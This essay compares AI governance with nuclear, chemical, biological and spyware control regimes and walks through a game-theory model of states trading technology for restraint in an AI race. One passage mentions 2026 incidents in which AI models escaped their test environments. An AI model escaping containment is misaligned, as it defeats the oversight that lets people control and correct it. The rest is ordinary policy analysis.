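Nuclear safeguards are the accounts and inspections used to check that countries with access to peaceful nuclear technology don't divert material to weapons. A country tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and compare what they find with the country's records. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters. They check plutonium that is ready for use in a weapon more often than fresh reactor fuel because they must find any discrepancy sooner.

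This method works for material that a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons program while accepting inspections of its declared sites. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. Countries may choose whether to join it.

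Countries accept nuclear inspections partly because nuclear technology is fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors working for the Soviet Union would steal their nuclear industry's secrets. But an inspector in a German reactor would learn almost nothing about German tanks, and the visit could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

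### The fuel bank

A country that gives up enriching uranium depends on foreign fuel, and a supplier might cut it off during a political quarrel. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is meant to reduce that risk. Since 2019, it has held up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for one large reactor. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million to start it, and several governments and the European Union paid most of the rest.

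A country can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for reasons that are not commercial or technical, it can't get fuel elsewhere, and it is in good standing with the inspectors. The IAEA decides by these criteria, so a supplier's government can't block a sale just because it dislikes the buyer. No country is known to have used the bank. That might mean the guarantee works or that the market was already reliable enough, but the lack of buyers doesn't show which.

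The bank did not lead Iran to stop enriching, and some developing countries suspected that its real purpose was to get them to give up their rights under Article IV. It can help a country that wants electricity and fears losing its fuel supply, but not one that wants the option of building a bomb. Foreign users of Anthropic's models had no comparable guarantee of supply when the US government ordered the company to cut them off in June 2026.

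### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Nine have them today. Supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty credit its offer of nuclear technology to countries that forgo weapons, but a 2026 essay on AI and the nuclear order, published in Russian by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval, gives much of the credit to other causes. South Korea and Taiwan ended their weapons programs under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland ended theirs because of the cost. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were determined to get nuclear weapons and succeeded.

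Civilian nuclear help may even have encouraged the spread of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, which he describes in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009). His *Spreading Temptation* (2009) reports that countries receiving such help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and more likely to get them. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann argues that a country with trained people and working equipment needs to spend less on a weapons program, so it may start one over a threat it would otherwise have tolerated. He concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

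Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow compiled the IAEA's own national assistance projects from 1972 to 2010 and found that help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium exploration, was strongly associated with the pursuit of weapons. Countries without weapons programs took part in slightly more medical and industrial projects. General enthusiasm for nuclear technology doesn't easily explain this pattern, because an enthusiastic country should have sought more help of every kind.

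Brown and Kaplow report that the IAEA spent about $400,000 on uranium prospecting and exploration in North Korea between 1987 and 1994. A former inspector told them that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons program came from sources developed with the agency's assistance. Member governments had little chance to spot such problems in advance. Of 1,565 projects that the US government flagged as possible risks from 1998 to 2006, only 3% had a description longer than a title.

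Miller's findings are more reassuring. Countries that had nuclear power reactors, or were building them, were not significantly more likely than other countries to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries that did seek them, those with power programs were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that a power program makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but he argues that it also creates political obstacles. Foreign suppliers, visible reactors and inspections give intelligence agencies more to observe, and a country that depends on imported fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions.

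Fuhrmann's result has a serious weakness: a country planning a bomb has a reason to sign civilian agreements, in which case the agreements would result from its plans rather than cause them. Counting agreements also gives a vague promise of cooperation the same weight as a working reactor. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal, in *Correspondence*. Kroenig's own research concerns a much narrower category, "sensitive" help such as weapons designs, bomb material or enrichment plants, and he too links it to the spread of weapons.

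Brown and Kaplow have the same difficulty separating cause from effect, and they acknowledge that causation probably runs in both directions. A policymaker may not need to settle the question, since supplying uranium technology to a country that has already decided to build a bomb is also a mistake.

Miller's result is weak for different reasons. Only about 30 countries have ever seriously explored nuclear weapons, so a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. In addition, the political restraints he describes exist because governments acted on their fear that reactors would spread the bomb. He calls that old belief a partly "self-defeating prophecy". If his finding led governments to relax the inspections, it might stop being true.

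The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. A power reactor under inspection, a training course and a uranium survey are all civilian nuclear help, but some would be more useful to a bomb-maker than others. The most defensible reading is that help became riskier as it got closer to producing bomb material, and that inspections and the threat of sanctions offset some of the risk. If so, a rich country sharing AI cautiously would start with finished services, such as reading X-rays, and would be much slower to share model weights or training methods.

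### Germs and the promise of exchange

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also gives members the right, under Article X, to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program after joining it. In 1979, anthrax accidentally released from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

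Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose trade secrets and defensive research. Both objections have some merit. A laboratory can grow a dangerous organism from a tiny sample and destroy it before inspectors arrive, and much of the equipment used to make weapons looks the same as the equipment in a vaccine factory.

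The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins held for hostile purposes but permits the same ones for medicine or protection. Because the rule depends on purpose, it also covers newly discovered organisms. The drawback is that an inspector can't tell what a fermenter is for just by looking at it.

### Export lists and the charge of a cartel

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and it had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. In 1985, supplier countries began meeting as the Australia Group to coordinate their export controls. The group now has 42 member countries and the European Union. It keeps common lists of chemicals, germs, toxins and equipment, and each government decides on its own export licenses. If one member refuses a sale, the others have agreed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale, which makes it harder for the buyer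 to get the goods from another member.

The lists cover many ordinary products. Thiodiglycol is used to make some inks and also mustard gas. Fermenters that hold 20 liters or more are listed because they can grow anthrax, though companies also use them to make vaccines and enzymes. The group therefore asks who is buying a product and why, rather than trying to separate safe products from dangerous ones. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask similar questions before they relax a model's restrictions.

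Iran and other developing countries have long objected that the Australia Group is a cartel of rich suppliers. They argue that a country that renounces biological weapons by joining the convention is entitled to the exchange that Article X promises, and that a private club has no right to add conditions. The group's members reply that the convention also forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons, so they have to check their exports. They add that they refuse few sales.

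Both sides have a point, because the convention contains both duties and no procedure for reconciling them, so suppliers decide for themselves. Refused licenses are also an incomplete measure of the burden, since they leave out buyers who never applied and companies that sold elsewhere to avoid the paperwork. Joining can change a country's view of such groups. India criticized them for years and then joined this one in 2018.

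### Inspecting chemical factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes much further than the Biological Weapons Convention. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their peaceful uses. Nerve agents such as sarin have almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold at most one tonne of such chemicals in total, for purposes like research. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but factories now use huge quantities of it to make plastics. The convention permits this but requires factories above a certain output to report what they make and accept inspections.

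To protect companies' trade secrets, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) limits what its inspectors may see, under rules the chemical industry helped write. By July 2023, OPCW members had destroyed every chemical weapons stockpile they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes, which a list of export controls could not have achieved.

The convention has not stopped every member government from using chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had kept using them. The schedules also lag behind chemistry. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, which the schedules did not yet list. Its use was already illegal because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but inspectors on routine visits look mainly for listed chemicals. An AI system that proposes thousands of new toxic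 molecules would widen this gap.

In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, Sofi (2026) points out that the OPCW can't require AI companies to show it their safety test results or consult it before releasing a model. It has 193 member states and deep knowledge of chemical weapons, and it has studied how AI could make them easier to design. AI companies have started hiring their own chemical weapons experts, who answer to company managers.

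### An export control on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology. In December 2013, they added tools for "intrusion software" to their control list, defining it roughly as software that evades a computer's defenses to take data or change how a program runs. They did this because European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

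The members tried to avoid restricting ordinary security work. They controlled the systems for producing, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, so that a person could still cross a border with an infected laptop. But a researcher who explains a newly found flaw to a software company often has to show how an attacker would exploit it, and that explanation can count as technology for developing intrusion software.

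When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most critical. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of export licenses. A company with engineers in several countries could have needed permission to discuss a flaw in its own product with its own staff. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, reportedly because of the legal uncertainty. Researchers at the contest reveal flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

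The United States went back to the other members with security experts in its delegation. In 2017, the group exempted the technology that people exchange when they report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The Commerce Department published a new rule in 2021 that added exceptions for most security work and set tighter limits for some governments and countries. The exemptions define permitted activities because nobody had found a definition of the code that covered the spyware but not the research.

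The control had some effect. In 2016, Italy withdrew the general export license of Hacking Team, one of the companies that had prompted the control. But how strictly exports are licensed depends on the government issuing the licenses. Israel, which is not a member of the group but applies similar controls, approved exports of the spyware Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists.

Eight years passed between the decision in 2013 and a workable American rule. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an international list of dangerous AI capabilities negotiated at Wassenaar's pace would describe models that had been obsolete for years.

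### What made the uses separable

The successful cases worked mainly because there was something inspectors could count, the dangerous step required a distinct kind of facility, and few countries could supply what a newcomer lacked.

| | Something to count | Distinct facilities | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Yes, by weight | Largely. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are separate from most reactors. | Yes |
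| Chemistry | Partly. Inspectors can check tonnes of listed chemicals. | Partly. Some ordinary factories could switch to weapons. | No |
| Biology | No. Organisms multiply. | Rarely | No, apart from some equipment |
| Intrusion software | No. Copies are free. | No | Only for commercial spyware |
| Training advanced AI | Yes, for chips | Large data centers, but the same ones serve every purpose. | Yes, for advanced chips |
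| Trained AI models | No. Copies are free. | No | At the frontier, but not several months later |

AI therefore looks somewhat like nuclear energy while a company is training a model and much more like software afterwards. Leaders of AI companies often make the nuclear comparison. According to Minval, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and Sam Altman of OpenAI often mentions the IAEA when asked about regulation. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a treaty under which only countries with adequate rules at home could have powerful chips.

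Belfield's proposal applies the uranium comparison to chips, where it fits best because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the advanced ones. But the comparison holds only in part. An inspector who counts chips can estimate how much training a country could do, but not whether it is training a medical model or a hacking model, and the finished model may be both. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Chip controls matter much less once a model's weights are public, because the source of dangerous capabilities is then widely available, more like the clay in the 1946 comparison than like uranium.

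Inspections of AI data centers would also reveal more than nuclear inspections do. A large data center may serve banks, hospitals and an army, so a government has more reason to fear what a foreign inspector would learn there than West Germany had in 1967. Technical checks on an AI agreement might reduce this problem, for instance by confirming how a chip was used without exposing the data.

The essay in Minval also describes two political differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas private companies build AI and have strong commercial reasons to spread it. The destruction of two cities also made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious. The AI incidents of 2026, in which models escaped from test environments, alarmed officials in Washington but did no harm on that scale, and most people have not experienced anything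 like them. According to the essay, such incidents alone are unlikely to sustain public support for lasting controls.

Zaidi and Dafoe note another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country can reliably destroy any attacker, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so it can accept a limit. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, and a government that accepts a limit gives up economic growth as well as military power.

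Military and civilian uses of a technology that are hard to tell apart can sometimes become easier to distinguish later. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, largely because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviets refused the inspections needed to distinguish them from missiles. By the early 1970s, both countries kept their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. Each country could now tell the two apart by satellite, and they agreed on limits without inspectors. In orbit, military and civilian uses became harder to distinguish, because spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly.

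AI developers could make dangerous uses easier to distinguish, for example by keeping models that can take over networks in a few specially secured data centers. Anthropic currently does nearly the opposite by selling one model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different filters. This is convenient for customers, but an outside inspector could not tell the two apart by looking at the weights.

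The nuclear comparison is also too pessimistic in one respect. A power reactor doesn't protect a city from a bomb, so sharing reactors was at best a reward for restraint. An AI model that finds and repairs software flaws protects the people who receive it and, to some extent, the country that shares it, even if the other side doesn't keep its promises.

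## When would states give up a capability in return for shared technology?

A government that promises not to develop a dangerous AI capability gives up a possible advantage, so it will usually want something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses game theory to examine when such a trade could last without anyone to enforce it. In the model, a country that is behind in AI stops competing, and the leader shares some discoveries with it. The paper is a preliminary draft that its authors asked readers not to cite, and apparently no journal has published it, so its results deserve more caution than those of a refereed paper. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, summarizes the main conclusions on its public page for the paper.

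### The rules of the game

Two countries have each made some AI discoveries, and the leader has made G more than the laggard. In every period, each country decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν and causes a failure with probability φ. A failure might be an accident, or a new tool that terrorists use, and it lowers both countries' payoffs by λ no matter which one caused it.

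After seeing the results, the leading country can share some or all of the discoveries the other lacks. The other country can use them without risk of failure, because the leading country has already tried them.

Each discovery is worth α per period to a country that has it to itself. If both countries have it, each gets α/2. So if the laggard has n discoveries and the leader has n + G, their benefits in each period are:

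- leader: αn/2 + αG
- laggard: αn/2

Eventually, one discovery ends the race. Stafford and Trager call it "transformative AI" and do not specify what it would be. Nobody knows in advance when it will come, but each discovery that goes beyond what either country already has is transformative with probability θ. The winner gains τ in every later period, and the other country loses κ. Both countries discount the future, so a benefit next period is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now.

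Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap at G. The leader doesn't have to share anything after the decisive discovery. Only fear of what follows a violation enforces the bargain. If the laggard does any research, or the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing when it has to, the bargain ends for good and the countries return to whatever they would have done without it, which may be an all-out race.

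Both countries can gain if the laggard stops its own research in return for the leader's technology. The leader is then certain to win the race, while the laggard gets new technology without paying for research. The two countries also suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is experimenting.

### A worked case

Stafford and Trager illustrate the model with these numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
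|---|---|---|
| δ | Worth today of a benefit of 1 next period | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance of a discovery in a period of research | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a discovery at the frontier is decisive | 0.1 |
| λφ | Expected cost to each country of the failures that one researching country causes per period | 0.25 |
| α | Benefit of a discovery per period | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's gain per period | 1 |
| κ | Loser's cost per period | 4 |

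With these values, a benefit of 1 in every future period is worth δ/(1 − δ) = 19 today. A new discovery is therefore worth 17.1 to a country that has it to itself and 8.55 to each country if they share it. The payoff is 19 for winning the race and −76 for losing it.

Suppose the laggard accepts the bargain. In each period there is a 36% chance that it receives a discovery worth 8.55, and a 4% chance that the leader wins, which costs the laggard 76. The leader's failures cost it 0.25. The expected total is

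0.36 × 8.55 − 0.04 × 76 − 0.25 = −0.21 per period.

The laggard's expected payoff over all future periods is about −2.4, after discounting and accounting for the chance that the race has already ended, so it would be slightly better off if all research stopped today. It accepts the bargain only when racing would leave it worse off.

The same calculation for the other choices gives the values below, in units of one period's research cost. The leader's columns show its values just after it makes a discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

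| Gap | Laggard accepts the bargain | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader keeps the discovery and races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | Bargain holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | Leader defects |

This reproduces Stafford and Trager's result that the bargain works when the laggard is two discoveries behind, fails at one because the laggard would rather race, and fails at three or more because the leader would. In a race, the laggard would win about 35% of the time from one discovery behind, 24% from two and 17% from three. Its chance from one behind is too good to give up, while its chance from three behind is too small for the leader to share technology to avoid a race.

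Even at a gap of 2, the leader gains less than 2% by sharing, so a small misjudgment could end the bargain.

### Why the right gap depends on the stakes

Stafford and Trager describe a Hopeless Laggard effect, in which a race is easiest to avoid when the laggard is far behind. They show that it occurs if and only if the everyday benefit of each discovery, α, is below a certain threshold. A distant laggard may then drop out without any bargain, because research costs more than it brings in, or the leader may keep sharing with it to avoid the failures that the laggard's own research would cause.

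If α is higher, even a laggard with no hope of catching up keeps doing research for the everyday benefits. The leader will then share only if the laggard might catch up, and the laggard will accept only if it is unlikely to. The bargain therefore works only at intermediate gaps, as in the worked case. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They find it when discoveries are frequent, any single discovery is unlikely to be decisive, the stakes of winning are high and α is in a middle range. If α is too high, the bargain fails at every gap. The Goldilocks result rests partly on numerical calculations, so it is less general than a full proof.

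High stakes help the two states reach a bargain. If the harm from losing the race falls from 4 to 1 in the worked case, the laggard accepts the bargain at every gap, but the leader refuses at every gap because it has too little to fear from losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, a race is less worth winning, but a leader also has less reason to offer its rival a bargain.

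They also argue that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, which makes a bargain easier. If the expected cost of failures in the worked case doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, the leader is willing to share at every gap, and the bargain then holds at any gap of 2 or more. Governments' beliefs about shared danger may therefore matter more than the exact size of the gap. A government that thinks warnings about AI are exaggerated will see little reason to share.

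### Why knowledge can work where money fails

The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment doesn't work without a court to enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and continue racing. With regular payments, the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, which weakens the laggard's threat to resume racing. Once the laggard is too far behind for racing to be worthwhile, the leader can stop paying.

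Suppose both countries expect payments to stop when the gap reaches six. At a gap of five, the laggard knows it is about to lose both its income and its chance of winning, so it may start racing. The leader foresees this and stops paying at four. The same reasoning can apply at every earlier step back to the first payment, in which case the countries never make the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the laggard advances with the leader and can still threaten to race.

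In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing technology works and payments fail mainly when discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is far off. Under some other conditions, only payments work.

One suggestion is that the leader could let the laggard use a model through an API instead of teaching it how the model works. This would probably work more as compensation than as reassurance. API access may be the safest thing for the leader to share but the least reassuring for the laggard, because a country that only uses a foreign model learns little about building one, unless it can distill the model, and so falls further behind each year.

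### When countries cannot check on each other

In the basic model, both countries see all of each other's research. Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do research in secret while it continues to receive the leader's discoveries. The laggard can't openly use anything it finds in secret, and a failure would expose it. For some parameter values, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. But the agreement can still hold if the decisive discovery is probably many periods away, or if failures are likely or damaging.

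The leader might also hide its discoveries. The laggard then can't tell whether the leader has broken its promise or has found nothing new, so the countries agree on a schedule for sharing, such as one discovery every five periods. This can work too, but if the leader has nothing new to share when the next discovery is due, the bargain collapses even though nobody cheated.

These results are encouraging, but each version hides only one country's actions, while the United States and China would each suspect the other. Stafford and Trager expect that a real agreement would often need a way to detect cheating on a large scale.

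Countries might also hold back without trading anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each speed up, slow down or pause. Safety research improves at a steady rate, and if the more advanced company gets ahead of that research, both companies face a growing risk of disaster. Both race when the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. At levels in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

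Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder. A company that can keep a new model hidden for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. AI companies already use models internally before anyone outside can test them. A rival might therefore value a promise to disclose such models, even if the two countries share no technology.

More information does not always reduce risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but other states may compete more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verifying AI research slows a race in its early stages but makes the final stage less stable. Inspection rules that work well now might need to change as the technology gets closer to giving one state a decisive advantage.

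### More than two countries

A laggard has less reason to give up a capability in return for technology if it can get that technology from a third country. Minnich (2025), in *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer*, argues that competition between the United States and China will probably give developing countries more opportunities to obtain technology. He compares great powers to the few large firms in a concentrated market, which may compete for customers or collude. A country with two eager suppliers can get AI without renouncing anything. It would have less choice if the United States and China made a deal with each other. Such a deal might help non-proliferation but hurt countries that want better terms.

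Most countries have no realistic chance of winning an AI race, so they can't get much by promising to stay out of one. They can instead offer to stop smugglers from reselling chips, allow inspections of data centers, prosecute people who misuse AI and support common rules. A bargain with Kenya or Peru would probably be about this kind of help, and the size of the technological gap would matter much less than it does between the United States and China.

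### Measuring the gap

In the model, everyone can count discoveries, but in practice two honest governments can disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that imprecise tests of AI could lead two countries into a war that each expects to win. The same disagreement could prevent a bargain. If the leader thinks the gap is three discoveries and the laggard thinks it is one, neither will accept the deal in the worked case, even if the true gap is two.

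Stafford and Trager suggest handing over all research completed before a certain date, or disclosing agreed milestones on a schedule. A date is easier to verify than a number of discoveries. But open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, so if a leader offered year-old models, other states could already download better ones. The leader would have to offer something newer, or something open-weight models don't provide, such as chips or skilled help.

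### Whether the shared technology is dangerous

In Stafford and Trager's model, the shared discoveries bring the laggard closer to the decisive one, which it has agreed to give up. People often describe non-proliferation bargains differently, as sharing technology that does not help the recipient build what it has given up. The leader in the model can accept helping the laggard because it advances too, so the gap stays the same. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, which is a reason to keep the gap from closing.

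The model also assumes that a discovery the leader has tested is harmless in the laggard's hands. That may be reasonable for a program that reads X-rays, but an offense-dominant capability stays dangerous after testing and becomes more dangerous as more people get it. The model leaves out small groups too, so it doesn't account for the risk that one steals the shared technology or buys it from a corrupt official. A terrorist group would not be party to the bargain and would not care if it collapsed.

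The bargain is sensitive to this assumption. Suppose that, in the worked case, each discovery the leader shares causes it some expected harm, for example because criminals might get hold of the discovery. At a gap of 2, an expected harm of about 0.16 per shared discovery is enough to make the leader stop sharing. That is less than 1% of what a discovery is worth to a country that has it to itself.

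Sharing can also protect the leader, since computer worms and epidemics cross borders. If each shared discovery brings the leader an expected benefit of about 0.10, it will also share at a gap of 3. At about 0.45, it will share at any gap. These thresholds depend on invented numbers, but a larger benefit makes the leader more willing to share whichever numbers are used. Defense-dominant technology is easier to share because the leader has its own reason to continue, even if the laggard can no longer threaten to race.

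A rival's general economic gains can still worry a state. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader and a laggard that each divide their resources between weapons and ordinary production. A country that becomes richer through shared technology can afford more of both. An AI system that makes farms and factories more productive may have no direct military use, but a government that expects a war with the recipient could refuse to share it.

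The model includes only the two racing countries. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a bargain might be too weak to protect others from the most dangerous technologies, and that it might also hurt them by delaying very beneficial ones.

### What a leader could offer

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into access to finished AI systems, resources for developing AI, and money. Security help and a voice in decisions could also be part of a bargain.

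| Offer | Main attraction | Main weakness as part of a bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model | Quick and cheap to provide | The supplier can cut it off. |
| Cloud computing | Recipients can train or adapt their own models. | The supplier can cut it off, and recipients can misuse it. |
| Chips or model weights | Recipients can keep using them if relations worsen. | The supplier has little control over how recipients use them. |
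| Money | Recipients can spend it on what they need most. | Payments may stop once the recipient has fallen behind. |
| Security help | It can protect the supplier too. | The two sides may have to reveal secrets. |
| A voice in decisions | It can protect the recipient's other benefits. | Leading states may ignore a vote they lose. |

Access to a model is probably the easiest offer to make, but many people would need help to use it. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest lower prices for poorer countries, as some software and streaming companies already charge. But users elsewhere could disguise their location to get the discount, and some AI companies were losing money at existing prices. Internet access is another obstacle, since only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were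 online in 2023.

Computing power is more flexible because recipients can use it to run models, adapt them or train new ones. Governments could pool it, much as European countries share the particle physics laboratory CERN, or they could pay for cloud computing. But it is of limited use without skilled people, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there. If an offer includes computers but no jobs for people who can use them, it might mostly benefit foreign consultants.

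Money avoids this problem because a government can spend it on electricity or schools if those are more urgent than AI. AI companies could give away part of their profits, or a public body could collect and distribute the money. But the companies may not make any profits to share, and if they do, shareholders may resist giving them away.

Security help fits the purpose of non-proliferation best, since protecting a country's laboratories and data centers makes theft harder, but it is sometimes hard to give. *Keep your enemies safer* examines why countries with experience in nuclear safety and security have sometimes helped others and sometimes not. It argues that simple methods are easier to share, while complex ones require scientists to work together closely enough to trust each other without revealing secrets. For example, an AI company could easily publish advice on passwords, but it would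 be much harder to show a Chinese laboratory how to protect its best model from American spies.

### What lagging states say they want

Dennis and colleagues describe three main motives for benefit sharing. Some supporters want economic growth in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, meaning that those countries can develop and regulate AI according to their own needs. Leading states may also want influence, customers or support for their rules. An arrangement can serve one of these aims and harm another. For example, free access to an American model could raise a country's incomes but make it more dependent on the United States.

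In official statements, developing countries tend to ask for more than access. In July 2025, the BRICS group, which includes India, Brazil, Ethiopia and Indonesia as well as China, called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and for developing countries to have fair access to the technology. A core part of India's national AI program is building its own applications on open-source models, which Indian developers can adapt and keep.

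The United States and China have both offered to share AI, mostly to win partners. In 2023, China made "shared benefits" a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative and promised support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. The United States announced a $100 million partnership for developing countries in 2024. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a program to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, partly to reduce other countries' reliance on technology from the United States' adversaries.

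None of these offers requires the recipient to give up a dangerous capability. They are closer to competing sales campaigns than to the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model. If poorer countries can get much of what they want by choosing a supplier, a non-proliferation agreement has to offer them more than the suppliers already do. It might offer them a voice in decisions, which neither Washington nor Beijing gives countries just for buying its chips.

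### Can countries trust a promise of access?

If leading states can withdraw access to shared technology, recipients have a reason to keep their promises, but a supplier can also cut off access for other reasons. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than if it had never received them. For example, a hospital that has replaced staff with a foreign AI service can't quickly rehire them if it loses access.

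Recipients have recent reason to worry about losing access. The US order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign users, including ENISA, though none of them had broken an agreement. A government that knows this will probably value access for its convenience, but would be unwise to give up its own AI program in return.

Suppliers can also set access conditions that keep recipients dependent, such as forbidding a country to develop competing models or requiring it to use one company's cloud service. Dennis and colleagues compare this with technology projects under the Kyoto Protocol climate treaty, in which restrictive patent and copyright terms made it harder for recipients to adapt green technology to local needs.

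A supplier's promise of continued access is more credible if breaking it would hurt the supplier. A company that earns much of its revenue abroad has a reason to oppose a shutdown, and a government whose own networks are safer because its neighbors use the same defenses has a reason not to order one. A recipient with a second supplier also has less to fear from losing the first. Giving recipients chips or older model weights would protect them best, but the supplier could then do little to stop misuse. If a country is trusted with hospital software but not with a model that can break into networks, it seems sensible to give it local copies of the safer systems and provide the dangerous ones only through access that the supplier can withdraw.

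The laggard's promise raises a similar problem. In the model, the laggard can resume research at any time from the same distance behind. A real laboratory that closes loses its staff within months, and its chips become outdated. After two years of compliance, the laggard may no longer be able to threaten to resume research, and the leader may stop sharing for the same reason it would have stopped paying. The laggard could keep a research team working on related but permitted problems, which Stafford and Trager think a practical agreement might allow. That would make the leader's promise more credible, but it would also make secret violations easier.

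Hardware might eventually make some promises harder to break. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with a separate processor that can prove how the chip has been used and enforce agreed limits. The same mechanism could also be used for coercion. If one group of countries designed the processor, it might build in a flaw that let it restrict the other group's chips. The paper suggests putting two processors in each device, one from each side, and locking the device if the processors disagree. That would stop either side from secretly loosening the rules, but a country could still disable its rival's chips by making its own processor disagree.

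## How could restrictions be enforced and checked across borders?

States that agree to restrict AI need a way to detect cheating, and a country that restricts AI on its own still has to guard against smuggling and theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes three measures. Compute security controls the chips that train and run models, information security protects model weights and research secrets, and AI security limits what people can do with a finished model.

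Hendrycks and colleagues want these levers mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to restrain each other instead by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them dominance. American chip controls, by contrast, are aimed largely at China, which makes it harder to win China's help against smugglers. Hendrycks and colleagues still hope China will want to guard its own chips for the same reason that the United States wants Russia to guard its uranium.

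### Chips

Chips are easier to control than model weights or uses of AI, since inspectors can count them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring sellers to get a license that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Officials would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Owners would also have to prove that they had scrapped obsolete chips, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

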